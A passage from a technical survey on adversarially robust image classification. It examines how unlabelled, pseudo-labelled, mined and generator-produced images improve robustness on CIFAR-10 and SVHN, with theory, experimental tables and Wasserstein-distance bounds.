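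Unlabelled collections usually contain pictures that belong to none of the classes. Carmon and colleagues modelled these as pure noise around the origin and let α be the fraction of examples that are relevant. Irrelevant examples reduce the signal to a fraction α of its size without reducing the noise, so the sufficient number of examples grows by a factor of 1/α². If half the examples are relevant, the 1.8 million become 7.2 million, of which 3.6 million are relevant. They also proved that for some θ, self-training does hardly better than guessing when it has fewer than a constant times the sufficient number.

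### What the other proofs assume

Uesato and colleagues proved nearly the same theorem with one labelled example. When σ is at most d^(1/4)/32, that example and a constant times ε²√d unlabelled ones give at most 1% robust error with high probability. The number of unlabelled examples matches, up to the constant, the number of labelled examples that Schmidt and colleagues needed.

The method of Zhai and colleagues makes it easiest to see why unlabelled examples help in this model. Two clouds of points centred on θ and −θ are most spread out along the line joining them. Principal component analysis finds this direction, which gives θ except for its sign, and a single labelled example then determines which end is positive. Their proof requires on the order of d unlabelled examples, compared with √d for self-training. That many are sufficient but may not be necessary, so the proofs do not show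 that self-training needs fewer unlabelled examples.

All these proofs depend on the unlabelled examples forming two clusters, one for each class. Najafi, Maeda and colleagues stressed in *Robustness to Adversarial Perturbations in Learning from Incomplete Data* (2019) that unlabelled data are useless for classification without some known relation between inputs and labels, and that a wrong assumption about this relation can make a classifier worse.

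Najafi and colleagues made the degree of trust adjustable. Their attacker may shift the whole distribution of examples, up to a limit on the total movement, instead of altering each one separately. For an unlabelled image, the learner computes the loss q under attack for each of the K possible labels and combines the results:

$$\frac1\lambda\log\Big(\frac1K\sum_{y}e^{\lambda q_y}\Big)$$

When λ is very negative, this is close to the smallest of the losses, so the learner in effect uses the label that best fits the network's prediction. At λ = 0 it is the average, and when λ is large and positive it is close to the largest loss, so the network trains mainly on the label that fits its prediction worst. With two classes and losses of 0.2 and 2.0, λ = −1 gives 0.74, between the minimum of 0.2 and the average of 1.1. Najafi and colleagues proved a bound on the error under attack that holds once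 the labelled share of the data exceeds a threshold. The threshold depends on the distribution and on the type of classifier. Changing λ and the other settings can lower it, but this weakens the bound.

Nobody knows whether photographs satisfy assumptions of this kind, so the case for unlabelled images rests mainly on experiments.

### Robust self-training on photographs

Carmon and colleagues turned the Gaussian procedure into a recipe for neural networks, which they called robust self-training:

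1. Train an ordinary classifier on the labelled images, without any attack.
2. Use this classifier to assign a pseudo-label to every unlabelled image.
3. Train a new network on all the images with a robust loss, treating the pseudo-labels as if they were true.

The first step deliberately used a non-robust classifier, because adversarial training lowers clean accuracy and would have made the pseudo-labels worse. The third step used the TRADES loss with β = 6, and each batch was half original images and half pseudo-labelled ones. Training used each original image about 100 times and each pseudo-labelled image about 10 times.

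The extra images for CIFAR-10 came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of 79 million pictures, each 32 pixels square, gathered through keyword searches on image search engines. CIFAR-10 is a hand-labelled subset of this collection. Most of the collection's pictures show nothing from the ten CIFAR-10 classes, so Carmon and colleagues trained a selection network with eleven outputs, one for each class and one for "none of these". They removed every picture close to a CIFAR-10 test image, which left about 66 million, and kept the 50,000 pictures per class on which the network was most confident, or 500,000 in total. Many of the pictures selected as frogs or deer showed neither animal, and Carmon and colleagues estimated that 90 to 95% of the selected images were relevant.

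They trained a WRN-28-10 on these images and the CIFAR-10 training set, and compared it with published networks under several PGD attacks at 8/255. The table gives each network's accuracy under the strongest attack they ran on it.

| Method | Extra images | Accuracy under attack | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust self-training | 500,000, pseudo-labelled | 62.5% | 89.7% |
| Adversarial pre-training | ImageNet, with labels | 57.4% | 87.1% |
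| TRADES | none | 55.4% | 84.9% |
| Adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues | none | 45.8% | 87.3% |
| Ordinary self-training | 500,000, pseudo-labelled | 0% | 96.4% |

The extra images raised accuracy under attack by seven points over TRADES and clean accuracy by almost five. Increasing β raises accuracy under attack but lowers clean accuracy. The last row shows that the images did not improve robustness under ordinary training. The 62.5% accuracy under attack was among the best results of 2019. The leading RobustBench entry in 2026 has 75.28% under AutoAttack, which is a harder test than the one used for the 62.5%.

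Part of such a gain could come from preventing robust overfitting. When Carmon and colleagues trained the same architecture on CIFAR-10 alone, accuracy under attack fell towards the end of training, while with the extra images it did not. The best checkpoint from the run without extra images reached 54.1% accuracy under attack, still 8.4 points below the network trained with them, so avoiding the late decline cannot be the whole benefit. Stronger data augmentation did not produce a comparable gain. Without early stopping, Cutout, which blanks out a random square of each image, raised accuracy from 47.5% to 51.2%, and AutoAugment, a learned set of distortions, left it almost unchanged at 47.4%.

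A more serious doubt is that the measured gain depends on the attack. Uesato and colleagues ran a similar experiment with Tiny Images and measured robustness with MultiTargeted, an attack that aims at each wrong class in turn. Their network trained with 200,000 extra images beat the TRADES network of the same depth by 5.07 points under a simple 20-step attack, but by only 0.77 points under MultiTargeted. A much deeper, 106-layer network reached 56.30% under MultiTargeted, against 52.58% for TRADES. But they did not report results for a network of that depth trained without the extra images, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the images from that of the depth.

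Certified accuracy avoids this difficulty because no future attack can lower it. Carmon and colleagues used randomised smoothing, in which the classifier adds Gaussian noise to an image many times and returns the network's most frequent answer. If one answer wins by a large enough margin, a theorem guarantees that no perturbation below a certain ℓ2 length can change it. For this version, they replaced the attack in training with random noise. The 500,000 images raised certified accuracy by about three to five points over most of the range of perturbation lengths. At an ℓ2 length of 0.435, certified accuracy rose from 58.6% to 63.8%, and clean accuracy from 77.9% to 80.7%. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and √3,072 × 2/255 is 0.435, so the guarantee also covers every ℓ∞ perturbation up to 2/255. That is only a quarter of the usual limit, but weak attacks cannot explain the gain there.

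### How much the labels matter

SVHN allows a cleaner test, because it comes with 531,000 extra labelled digits besides its core training set of 73,000. Carmon and colleagues could use the extra digits with their true labels or replace those labels with pseudo-labels, without having to select any images. They trained a WRN-16-8 at a limit of 4/255.

| Training images | Accuracy under PGD attack | Clean accuracy |
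|---|---|---|
| 73,000 labelled | 75.3% | 94.7% |
| 73,000 labelled and 531,000 pseudo-labelled | 86.0% | 97.1% |
| 604,000 labelled | 86.4% | 97.5% |

Adding the extra images with pseudo-labels gained 10.7 points, compared with 11.1 for true labels. Certified accuracy for an ℓ2 length of 0.435 was 65.0% without the extra images, 69.7% with pseudo-labels and 70.0% with true labels. But the extra digits are easy to classify, and only 1.6% of their pseudo-labels were wrong. The experiment shows that almost perfect pseudo-labels are nearly as good as true ones, but it doesn't show that labels hardly matter.

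Uesato and colleagues tested the stronger claim by keeping the labels of only 4,000 CIFAR-10 images and treating another 32,000 as unlabelled. Their best method, UAT++, trains on attacked images with fixed pseudo-labels and adds a stability term like that of TRADES. It reached 54.1% accuracy under a 20-step attack, compared with 32.5% for the best supervised method on the 4,000 labelled images and 55.5% with true labels for all 36,000 images. By these figures, the 32,000 extra images gave 94% as much gain without labels as with them, slightly less than the "over 95%" in the paper's abstract. With 2,000 and 1,000 labels, accuracy under attack dropped to 51.9% and 47.7%.

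Uesato and colleagues also varied the quality of the pseudo-labels by training the labelling classifier on between 500 and 20,000 images, which gave error rates from 48% down to 7%. Accuracy under attack stayed nearly flat while the error rate was between 7% and 23%. Even with 48% of the labels wrong, accuracy under attack was 6.3 points higher than without the unlabelled images. In ordinary training, each additional point of pseudo-label error lowered accuracy by about 0.8 points. The researchers concluded that the unlabelled images mainly help the model learn stability, and that wrong labels do little to hinder this.

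Zhang, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Where is the Bottleneck of Adversarial Learning with Unlabeled Data?*, disagreed and blamed poor pseudo-labels for limiting the gain. A classifier trained on only 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images got about 73% of its pseudo-labels right, and adding unlabelled images did not improve it because it was not trained on them. They replaced it with two networks trained together. Each learns from the labelled images and is also trained to agree with the other on the unlabelled ones, so that one can correct the other's mistakes. To keep the two from gradually becoming copies of each other, they also trained each network on adversarial examples made against its partner. Between 80% and 90% of the pseudo-labels were then correct, and adversarial training on them gave higher clean and robust accuracy than robust self-training did.

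The two findings conflict less than they appear to. An error rate of 27% is just above the range in which Uesato and colleagues found accuracy nearly constant. The networks also differed, as Zhang, Han and colleagues used small ones with 10 and 13 layers. Pseudo-label quality therefore seems to matter when labels are scarce, but it is very unlikely to have been the main limit in the CIFAR-10 experiment of Carmon and colleagues, whose labelling classifier had 96.0% test accuracy.

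Unlabelled images do improve stability, but much of their value on CIFAR-10 depends on reasonably good labels. When Carmon and colleagues dropped the pseudo-labels and only penalised changes in the network's answer, accuracy under attack was 56.5% instead of 62.5%, with the same 500,000 images and architecture. In the 4,000-label experiment of Uesato and colleagues, the stability term alone gained at least 12.9 points over supervised training, a little more than half of what true labels gained. Zhai and colleagues used the network's own current answers as labels for 40,000 CIFAR-10 images, alongside 10,000 true labels. This raised accuracy under a 7-step attack from 37.5% to 42.5%, compared with 50.0% when all 50,000 true labels were used. Fixed pseudo-labels from an accurate ordinary classifier do better, probably because a network in adversarial training is never accurate enough to produce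 good labels for itself.

Carmon and colleagues also measured how few labels robust self-training needs with the 500,000 mined images. They kept the labels on only a few thousand CIFAR-10 images and trained the labelling classifier on those. With 8,000 labels, the final network was about as robust as the best network trained on all 50,000 labels without extra images, and with 2,000 labels it was only about two points worse. But the network that selected the 500,000 images was trained on every CIFAR-10 label, so the experiment used far more label information than 8,000 labels contain. Carmon and colleagues acknowledged this but argued that a slightly worse selection would have changed little.

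### Which images help, and how many

Their evidence for this was a test in which they replaced some or all of the 500,000 images with random pictures from Tiny Images, keeping the total constant, and trained a smaller network. Without extra images, this network had 52.1% accuracy under attack. When 80% of the extra images were relevant, the gain was about as large as with the undiluted set. At 50% it was smaller but still noticeable, and with only random pictures it was negligible. Certified training was more sensitive, and extra images lowered its accuracy when 20% or fewer of them were relevant.

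These results roughly fit the theory, since at α = 0.8 the required number rises only by a factor of 1/0.64, or about 1.6. They also add a condition to the original idea, which is that the extra images must resemble the test images. A trainer can penalise instability around any picture, but stability around random pictures did not carry over to photographs of the ten classes. On CIFAR-10, finding suitable images required a classifier trained on labels.

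Even carefully chosen unlabelled images may be a poor match for the labelled ones. In the 4,000-label experiment, Uesato and colleagues replaced the 32,000 unlabelled CIFAR-10 images with others from Tiny Images. Accuracy under attack fell from 54.1% to 48.6%, which was still 16 points higher than with no unlabelled images. People had chosen the CIFAR-10 images, rejecting drawings and scenes with more than one object, so those images reflected some human judgement even without their labels.

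The same group found that adding more images can lower accuracy. They selected images by search keyword and by the confidence of a CIFAR-10 classifier. Increasing the set from 100,000 to 200,000 images raised accuracy under the MultiTargeted attack from 52.64% to 53.35%, but 500,000 lowered it to 48.99%, and clean accuracy fell from about 86% to 78%. They attributed the drop to the greater number of irrelevant images in the largest set. Some classes also had fewer than 50,000 suitable images, so the group filled the gaps with duplicates. Carmon and colleagues obtained their best result with 500,000 images from the same collection, which suggests that the selection mattered more than the number, although the two groups also trained their models differently.

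Mining also risks bringing test images into the training set. In the first version of their paper, Uesato and colleagues removed only exact copies of the CIFAR-10 test images. When they also removed near-copies, about a million pictures in all, accuracy under attack fell by between 0.5 and 2 points across their experiments. The drop is small compared with the gains when labels are few, but 2 points is more than the 0.77-point gain over TRADES under the MultiTargeted attack.

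Carmon and colleagues repeated their main CIFAR-10 experiment with random subsets of the 500,000 images. With 100,000 images, they got about half the full gain. With 40,000, the network was less robust than TRADES, probably because they had not adjusted the training settings for so few images. Returns seemed to diminish even on a logarithmic scale, so another seven points might require a very large number of images. But they were wary of extrapolating, because longer training or a larger network might have made better use of the same data.

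If most of the images add little, a trainer might keep only the useful ones. *Efficient Semi-Supervised Adversarial Training via Latent Clustering-Based Data Reduction* (2025) proposes selecting or generating a small set of images close to the boundary where an intermediate classifier changes its answer, because an attacker can most easily push these images across it. The method uses this boundary as a guide to which images are hard to classify, since attacking every candidate to see which predictions change would take so much computation that it would defeat the purpose. In 2019, by contrast, both groups that mined Tiny Images kept the pictures on which their classifiers were most confident. Choosing images near the boundary is risky because pseudo-labels are least reliable there, and an image that belongs to none of the classes may well lie there too.

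Researchers can no longer test such selection rules on the original source, Tiny Images. Its creators withdrew the dataset in 2020 after outside researchers found slurs among its category names and offensive pictures. The creators also asked others to stop using it and delete their copies.

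## The view that a generator can supply the missing images

Robust self-training needs a large set of photographs similar to the benchmark's, and CIFAR-10 no longer had one after Tiny Images was withdrawn. In 2021 two groups argued that a generative model could supply these images, even if it was trained only on the benchmark's own training images. Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, reached 66.10% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 this way, more than any RobustBench entry that used external data had reached at the time. Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models*, proved a limit on how much less robust a classifier can be on real images than on generated ones.

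The claim went against a common belief that generated images lack diversity and that a classifier trained on them will therefore be less accurate than one trained on the originals. Gowal and colleagues argued that robust training is different because it needs many more images.

### Generating, labelling and training

The procedure is robust self-training with generated images in place of mined photographs:

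1. Train a generative model and an ordinary classifier on the benchmark's training images.
2. Sample a large number of images from the generator and give each one the label that the ordinary classifier predicts.
3. Adversarially train a new network on a mixture of original and generated images.

For CIFAR-10, Gowal and colleagues used a DDPM that had learned from the training images without their labels. They sampled until they had 100,000 images per class, a million in all. The labels came from a WRN-28-10 with 95.68% clean accuracy. The third step minimises

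$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in\text{train}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\hat{\mathcal D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,\tilde y(x))\Big]$$

where 𝒟̂ is the generator's distribution and ỹ(x) is the pseudo-label of x. In practice the mixing factor α is the share of original images in each batch. At α = 1 this is plain adversarial training, and at α = 0 the network sees only generated images.

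Because there are only 50,000 original images, α also controls how often each one is repeated in training. A standard run by Gowal and colleagues processed about 20 million images. With α = 0.3, 6 million of those are originals, so each original appears about 120 times and each of the million generated images about 14 times. Raising α makes the training images more realistic and their labels more reliable, but it also repeats the same originals more often. The best value differs between generators, and researchers find it by trial. Sehwag and colleagues chose a weight of 0.4 for the original images, with up to 10 million DDPM images and labels from a classifier with 99.0% clean accuracy.

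Later work often skips the labelling step by using a class-conditional generator, whose images come with labels. Wang and colleagues did this with EDM and used an ordinary classifier only to select images. To get a million images, they generated five million and kept the 20% of each class that the classifier scored highest. For larger sets, they kept every generated image and lowered the share of original images from 0.3 to 0.2. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* also used a diffusion model's internal representations as a training signal, and found that this improved robustness beyond what the generated images achieved alone.

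### Four conditions for generated images to be enough

Gowal and colleagues stated four conditions under which a network trained on generated images and pseudo-labels would be as robust as one trained on the whole population of real images with true labels. They assumed that no two realistic images with different labels lie within the perturbation limit of each other.

| Condition | What it requires |
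|---|---|
| Accurate labels | The labelling classifier is right on every realistic image. |
| Matching distribution | The generator produces each sort of realistic image exactly as often as it occurs in reality. |
| No conflicting labels | The generator never produces an image that lies within the limit of a realistic one but gets a different label from the labelling classifier. |
| Coverage | Every region of realistic images has some chance of appearing, however small. |

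Their first proposition is that accurate labels and a matching distribution are sufficient for networks of limited capacity, which can represent only some functions. The proof takes one line, because the same images with the same labels give the same training objective.

The second proposition says that if the network has unlimited capacity, the generator no longer has to match the real distribution. It only needs accurate labels, no conflicting labels and coverage of all realistic images. Without conflicts, some function classifies every generated image correctly under every allowed perturbation, and an unlimited network can find it and bring its training error to zero. That network must also be robust on realistic images, because the generator sometimes produces images in every region of them, and a vulnerability in any region would raise the training error above zero.

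If a generator produces 99 blurs for every realistic picture, a small network can lower its average error most by classifying the blurs well, even if that makes it worse on the realistic pictures. A large enough network can classify both kinds well.

Both propositions are about the best possible network given unlimited generated images, so they don't establish how many images a trainer needs. No real generator meets the conditions exactly, because a model fitted to 50,000 photographs will not reproduce the population those photographs came from. The propositions also don't establish how much robustness is lost when a generator only comes close to meeting the conditions, so Gowal and colleagues used experiments to find out.

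### Violating the conditions on purpose

They violated the conditions one at a time and measured robust accuracy under AutoAttack combined with the MultiTargeted attack. To test the condition on labels, they replaced the usual labelling classifier with weaker ones, the worst of which had 74.47% clean accuracy.

| Network | No generated images | Generated images, labeller 74.47% accurate | Generated images, labeller 95.68% accurate |
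|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 54.44% | 58.15% | 60.73% |
| WRN-70-16 | 57.14% | 59.83% | 63.58% |

If the labeller does about as well on generated images as on test images, a quarter of the pseudo-labels in the middle column were wrong. The smaller network still kept about 59% of the gain and the larger one about 42%. Uesato and colleagues similarly found that, with real photographs, robust accuracy fell only slowly as the pseudo-labels got worse. The images can therefore help without perfect labels, although good labels add several points.

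To test the conditions on the generator, Gowal and colleagues needed a "real" distribution they could sample at will, so they treated images from BigGAN, an older type of generator, as real. They trained networks on mixtures of BigGAN images and very blurry images from a much cruder generator, then tested every network on 10,000 unseen BigGAN images. As the share of BigGAN images in the training mixture rose, networks of every size approached perfect robust accuracy, and capacity mattered less.

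They then kept the blurry images at 99% of the mixture and varied how many of the ten classes the remaining 1% came from. Each added class extended the coverage without bringing the overall distribution close to the real one. Large networks gained much more from the added classes than small ones did. With all ten classes present, the WRN-70-16 was 17.37 points ahead of the much smaller ResNet-18. This is roughly what the second proposition predicts, since coverage should be enough only for a network with spare capacity.

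But BigGAN images are easier to classify robustly than the photographs they replace. When Gowal and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10 on BigGAN images alone, its robust accuracy was 51.61 percentage points higher on new BigGAN images than on CIFAR-10 test images. A large network may be much less able to make up for a poor generator when the real images are as varied as CIFAR-10's.

### Why even blurry images help a little

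The crude generator in these tests was a Gaussian distribution fitted to each class. Gowal and colleagues took the 5,000 training images of a class, used principal component analysis to reduce each to 200 numbers, and computed the mean and covariance of those numbers. To make a new image, they drew 200 numbers from the Gaussian with that mean and covariance and reversed the reduction. The images are smears of colour with at best a hint of an object.

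They added a million of these images to the CIFAR-10 data used to train a WRN-28-10. Robust accuracy improved whenever originals made up between 50% and 90% of each batch. The best share, 80%, raised it from 54.44% to 55.37%. When originals made up less than half of each batch, the blurry images lowered robust accuracy.

The gain of 0.93 points is small, and some of it may be luck, because it is the best result from several mixtures and ten networks trained without generated images varied by about 0.39 points. But chance alone is unlikely to explain an improvement at every mixing share from 50% to 90%.

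Gowal and colleagues used their second proposition to explain the gain, arguing that random blurs extend the coverage. Strictly, the blurs don't extend it, because an image has 3,072 values and the blurs of each class vary in only 200 directions. The generator therefore cannot produce images in most regions where photographs lie.

Xing, Song and Cheng later gave a better reason in *Why Do Artificially Generated Data Help Adversarial Robustness?* (2022). They studied the same procedure for linear and logistic regression, where they could calculate the excess robust loss almost exactly. This loss consists mainly of a label term, which comes from the labeller's mistakes, and a generator term, which comes from the difference between generated and real inputs and from the finite number of generated inputs.

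In ordinary training, pseudo-labelled inputs bring no net benefit, because a model trained on an endless supply of them reproduces the labeller, including its mistakes. Under attack, the loss depends less on those mistakes, so the error they add is smaller than the error of adversarial training on the original data alone. Unlabelled inputs also provide information that is useful for robustness. In linear regression, the ordinary best weights depend only on how the output varies with the input, but the best robust weights also depend on the covariance of the inputs, which a learner can estimate without labels.

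The generator's error explains the blurs. It has a variance part, which shrinks as the data grow, and a squared bias, which remains however many images the generator supplies. If the originals have a weight of α and the generated images are numerous enough to add almost no variance of their own, the variance from the originals is multiplied by α² and the squared bias by (1 − α)².

| Share of originals (α) | Remaining variance from the originals | Share of the generator's squared bias that counts |
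|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.8 | 64% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 25% |
| 0.2 | 4% | 64% |

At α = 0.8, a learner removes over a third of the variance and takes on hardly any of the bias, so a small share of generated data can help even when the generator is bad. At low α the bias dominates. Gowal and colleagues saw this pattern with the blurry images, though a result for linear models is only suggestive about a WRN-28-10. The main theorem also assumes that the generator is independent of the labelled training data. This is reasonable for mined photographs but false for generators fitted to the training set, and Xing and colleagues had to treat those case by case.

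### How much robustness can be lost between generated and real images

Sehwag and colleagues asked how a classifier's robustness changes when it moves from generated images to real ones. They defined the average robustness Rob(h, D) of a classifier h on a distribution D as the average distance from an example to the nearest input that h gets wrong. An example that h already misclassifies has distance zero.

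Let D be the real distribution, D̃ the generator's, and S a training set sampled from D̃. Then

$$\mathrm{Rob}(h,D)\;\ge\;\underbrace{\mathrm{Rob}(h,S)}_{\text{training robustness}}-\underbrace{\big|\mathrm{Rob}(h,\tilde D)-\mathrm{Rob}(h,S)\big|}_{\text{generalisation penalty}}-\underbrace{\big|\mathrm{Rob}(h,D)-\mathrm{Rob}(h,\tilde D)\big|}_{\text{distribution-shift penalty}}$$

The generalisation penalty is the drop in performance from the generated training images to new images from the same generator. Sampling more images can reduce it, and this takes only computing time. The distribution-shift penalty is the further drop from generated images to real ones, which more sampling doesn't reduce.

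Their main theorem bounds this second penalty by the conditional Wasserstein distance between the two distributions. To compute that distance, take one class at a time and match its real images with its generated ones so that the average distance between partners is as small as possible. Then average over the classes. If real and generated images have the same class frequencies, every classifier h satisfies

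$$\big|\mathrm{Rob}(h,\tilde D)-\mathrm{Rob}(h,D)\big|\;\le\;\mathrm{cwd}(D,\tilde D)$$

The proof uses the triangle inequality. Suppose x is a real image and x″ is its generated partner. The partners must share a class because what counts as an error depends on the correct label. The error nearest x″ is then also an error for x, so the distance from x to its nearest error is at most the distance from x to x″ plus the distance from x″ to its nearest error. Averaging over all pairs gives the bound in one direction, and swapping the real and generated images gives the other.

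To illustrate the bound, suppose inputs are points on a line, and the classifier labels points above zero "positive" and points below zero "negative". Real positive examples are equally likely to be at 2 or 4, and real negative examples at −2 or −4. Each generator below produces negative examples that mirror its positive ones.

| Source | Positive examples | Average robustness | Distance from the real distribution | Robust accuracy at ε = 2.5 |
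|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real data | 2 and 4 | 3 | 0 | 50% |
| Generator A | 3 and 5 | 4 | 1 | 100% |
| Generator B | 3 only | 3 | 1 | 100% |

Generator A places every example one unit too far from the boundary, so average robustness on its examples is 4 instead of 3. This difference equals the distance between the generated and real distributions, so the bound is exact. Sehwag and colleagues proved that for any classifier, some distribution makes the bound exact, so no smaller bound can hold for every pair of distributions.

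Generator B produces only typical examples, as a generator that lacks diversity might. Its distance from the real distribution is also 1, but average robustness is 3 on both real and generated data, so the bound is loose here. An attacker with a limit of 2.5 can push the real example at 2 across the boundary but not the generated one at 3, so robust accuracy is 50% on real data and 100% on generated data. The theorem concerns the average distance to an error, but benchmarks report robust accuracy, the share of images that survive attacks within a fixed limit, which can differ even when the average distance is the same.

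### What the bound leaves open

The theorem does not show that the shift is small for any particular generator. Sehwag and colleagues checked the theorem on ten artificial classes, each a 128-dimensional Gaussian, because they could compute a Wasserstein distance exactly for these. Nobody knows the real distribution of photographs, and the distance is hard to estimate from samples, so they ranked image generators by a measure based on how well a classifier can tell real from generated images under attack.

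Direct measurements show that generators can differ greatly. The network trained on BigGAN images had over 50 points lower robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images than on new generated images. For a network trained on a million DDPM images, the gap was only 5.74 points. The theorem applies equally to both generators and would not have shown which was better.

It also contains no comparison with training on real images alone, which has no distribution-shift penalty but a large generalisation penalty, as the 50-point gap on CIFAR-10 shows. Generated images help only if they reduce the generalisation penalty by more than the shift adds, which has to be tested by experiment. On CIFAR-10, images generated by DDPM did help. A WRN-28-10 trained on them alone had 58.43% robust accuracy on real test images, compared with 54.44% for one trained on the original images alone.

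Sehwag and colleagues extended the theorem to mixtures. If a fraction p of the data is real, the bound on the shift falls to 1 − p times the original distance, so with p = 0.4 a distance of 1 becomes 0.6. This doesn't prove that mixing is better than using real data alone, because with only real data p = 1 and the bound is zero. It also assumes that the real part of the mixture is the whole real distribution, whereas a trainer reuses the same 50,000 images.

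Bounds for ordinary training have similar limits. *Toward Understanding Generative Data Augmentation* (2023) pointed out that standard generalisation bounds require independent draws from a single distribution, while a generator's distribution generally differs from the true one. Kua and Song (2026), in *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data*, extended that analysis and tested it with four generators, each trained only on the classifier's own training set. Their bound rises with the distance between real and generated images and falls as the training set grows. Across six datasets, adding generated images sometimes raised clean accuracy and sometimes lowered it. On five of the six, generators tended to help less when the classifiers could more easily tell their images from real ones. This is consistent with the bound, but the bound did not predict the size of the largest gains.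 Simple transformations of the original images also achieved most of those gains. None of the classifiers was tested against attacks, so the results are more relevant to the theory than to robustness.

Closeness to the real distribution may not be the right target. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness Through the Contrastive-Guided Diffusion Process*, Ouyang, Xie and Cheng (2023) returned to the Gaussian model and asked which generated data would give the most robust linear classifier. The best centre for that data is a multiple of θ with every coordinate reduced by ε, rather than the true mean θ itself. The larger the multiple, the lower the robust error.

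In the earlier example with ε = 0.1, one coordinate of θ is 1.1 and the other 49 are 0.1. Reducing each by 0.1 leaves 1 and 49 zeros. Averaging enough well-labelled examples from generated clouds centred at this reduced θ gives a classifier that ignores the 49 coordinates an attacker can cancel, and its robust error is about 16%. Averaging unlimited real examples gives about 20%. Moving the generated clouds further apart increases their Wasserstein distance from the real ones but improves the classifier. The generated examples help because averaging is the wrong method for this problem, and adversarial training might not need such help. Still, although a small distance guarantees against large losses, the generator with the smallest distance need not be the most useful.

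### New images or variations on old ones

Generated images can replace missing photographs only if they differ from the photographs the network already has, a property Gowal and colleagues called complementarity. Cropping, blending or covering parts of a training image can produce any number of variants, but each stays close to the original. Gowal and colleagues suggested that this is why such transformations had helped adversarial training so little, and that samples from a generator could cover parts of the real distribution that the training set misses.

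To test this, they compared 10,000 images of each kind with 10,000 CIFAR-10 training images and the 10,000 test images. They described every image by the features that FID uses, reduced to 100 numbers. For each new image, they recorded whether its nearest neighbour was a training image, a test image or another new image of the same kind. With a perfect generator, each of the three would be the nearest neighbour a third of the time.

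| Kind of image | Nearest to a training image | Nearest to a test image | Nearest to another of its kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| mixup (blends of two training images) | 90.34% | 3.91% | 5.75% |
| Gaussian fitted to each class | 0.13% | 0.22% | 99.65% |
| VDVAE | 11.97% | 12.14% | 75.89% |
| BigGAN | 14.97% | 14.81% | 70.22% |
| StyleGAN2 | 28.13% | 27.22% | 44.65% |
| DDPM | 29.29% | 29.17% | 41.54% |

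Nine in ten mixup images are closest to a training image. DDPM images are closest to a test image, which the generator never saw, as often as to a training image. An even split between training and test images is not enough by itself, because the Gaussian blurs also have one, yet almost all of them are closest to other blurs. Across the five generators, the smaller the share of images closest to others from the same generator, the higher the robust accuracy of the networks trained on them.

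DDPM images also cover the range of real images nearly as well as the training images do. Gowal and colleagues matched each DDPM image with its closest test image, and the matches included 49.1% of the test set. The figure was 52.3% for real training images and 12.2% for the Gaussian blurs.

An earlier version of the work, *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021), applied a similar test to the photographs that Carmon and colleagues had mined from Tiny Images. Using features from a different network, it found that 30.1% of the mined photographs were nearest to a training image and 29.2% to a test image. Of the DDPM images, 21.8% were nearest to a training image, 20.2% to a test image and 58.1% to another DDPM image. By this measure, generated images were better than any transformation of the originals but not as good as new photographs.

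The result depends somewhat on the features. When Gowal and colleagues repeated their test with that second kind of feature, slightly more DDPM images were nearest to one of the generator's training images (31.2%) than to a test image (26.4%). They advised caution about these numbers because distance between features is an inaccurate measure of how similar two images are.

The test is also less sensitive to copying than it appears. Gowal and colleagues wrote that a generator which memorised the training set would have all its nearest neighbours there. But the comparison included only 10,000 of the 50,000 training images, so the originals of four copies in five would be missing. If those copies fell near the three groups about equally often, except where two copies of the same picture matched each other, a generator that only copied would have roughly 40% of its nearest neighbours among the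 training images and 22% among the test images. The even split for DDPM is good evidence against copying on that scale, but the test could miss a generator that copied a few per cent of its images.

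## The view that the gain is not a larger sample

A generator trained only on CIFAR-10 has seen no other photographs, so its images add no information to the original labelled data, yet Xing and colleagues pointed out that they still improve robustness. The 50,000 original images may be enough to train a more robust network than adversarial training normally produces, and the generated images may help to produce it. In 2021, Rebuffi and colleagues started from a similar question, whether training could make better use of the original images.

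### What a generator cannot add

The lower bound of Schmidt and colleagues applies to any procedure that starts from n examples, including one that first fits a generator to them and then trains a classifier on a million generated images. Randomness in generating the images does not change this, because the bound holds for each fixed sequence of random numbers and therefore also on average.

The Gaussian model, with its two round clouds centred on θ and −θ, makes the point concrete. A learner averages yx over 100 examples, which gives an estimate of θ with an error variance of σ²/100 in each coordinate. The learner then builds a generator from two Gaussian clouds centred on this estimate and its opposite, draws 10,000 labelled samples, and averages those. The second average contains the whole error of the first, plus some sampling noise of its own:

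$$\frac{\sigma^2}{100}+\frac{\sigma^2}{10{,}000}=0.0101\,\sigma^2$$

| Data averaged | Error variance in each coordinate |
|---|---|
| 100 real examples | 0.0100σ² |
| 10,000 samples from a generator fitted to those 100 | 0.0101σ² |
| Both, with half the weight on each | 0.010025σ² |
| 10,000 real examples | 0.0001σ² |

Drawing more samples from the generator lowers the variance towards 0.01σ² but never below it. Robust error is limited in the same way. In the earlier case with a million dimensions, σ = 20 and ε = 0.25, a classifier that averaged 16 examples had a robust error of 57%. Adding a million samples from a generator fitted to those 16 would leave the error at 57%, while adding ten real examples would bring it below 1%.

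The argument does not apply to pseudo-labelled photographs, which are new draws from the population, or to a generator trained on photographs from outside the benchmark. In both cases the sample size n is larger.

### Why a generator can help anyway

The lower bound limits what the best possible algorithm can achieve, and adversarial training may be far from the best. Rice and colleagues raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by eight points through early stopping alone, without new images. In the Gaussian example, by contrast, the plain average is already nearly optimal, which is why the generator has nothing to improve.

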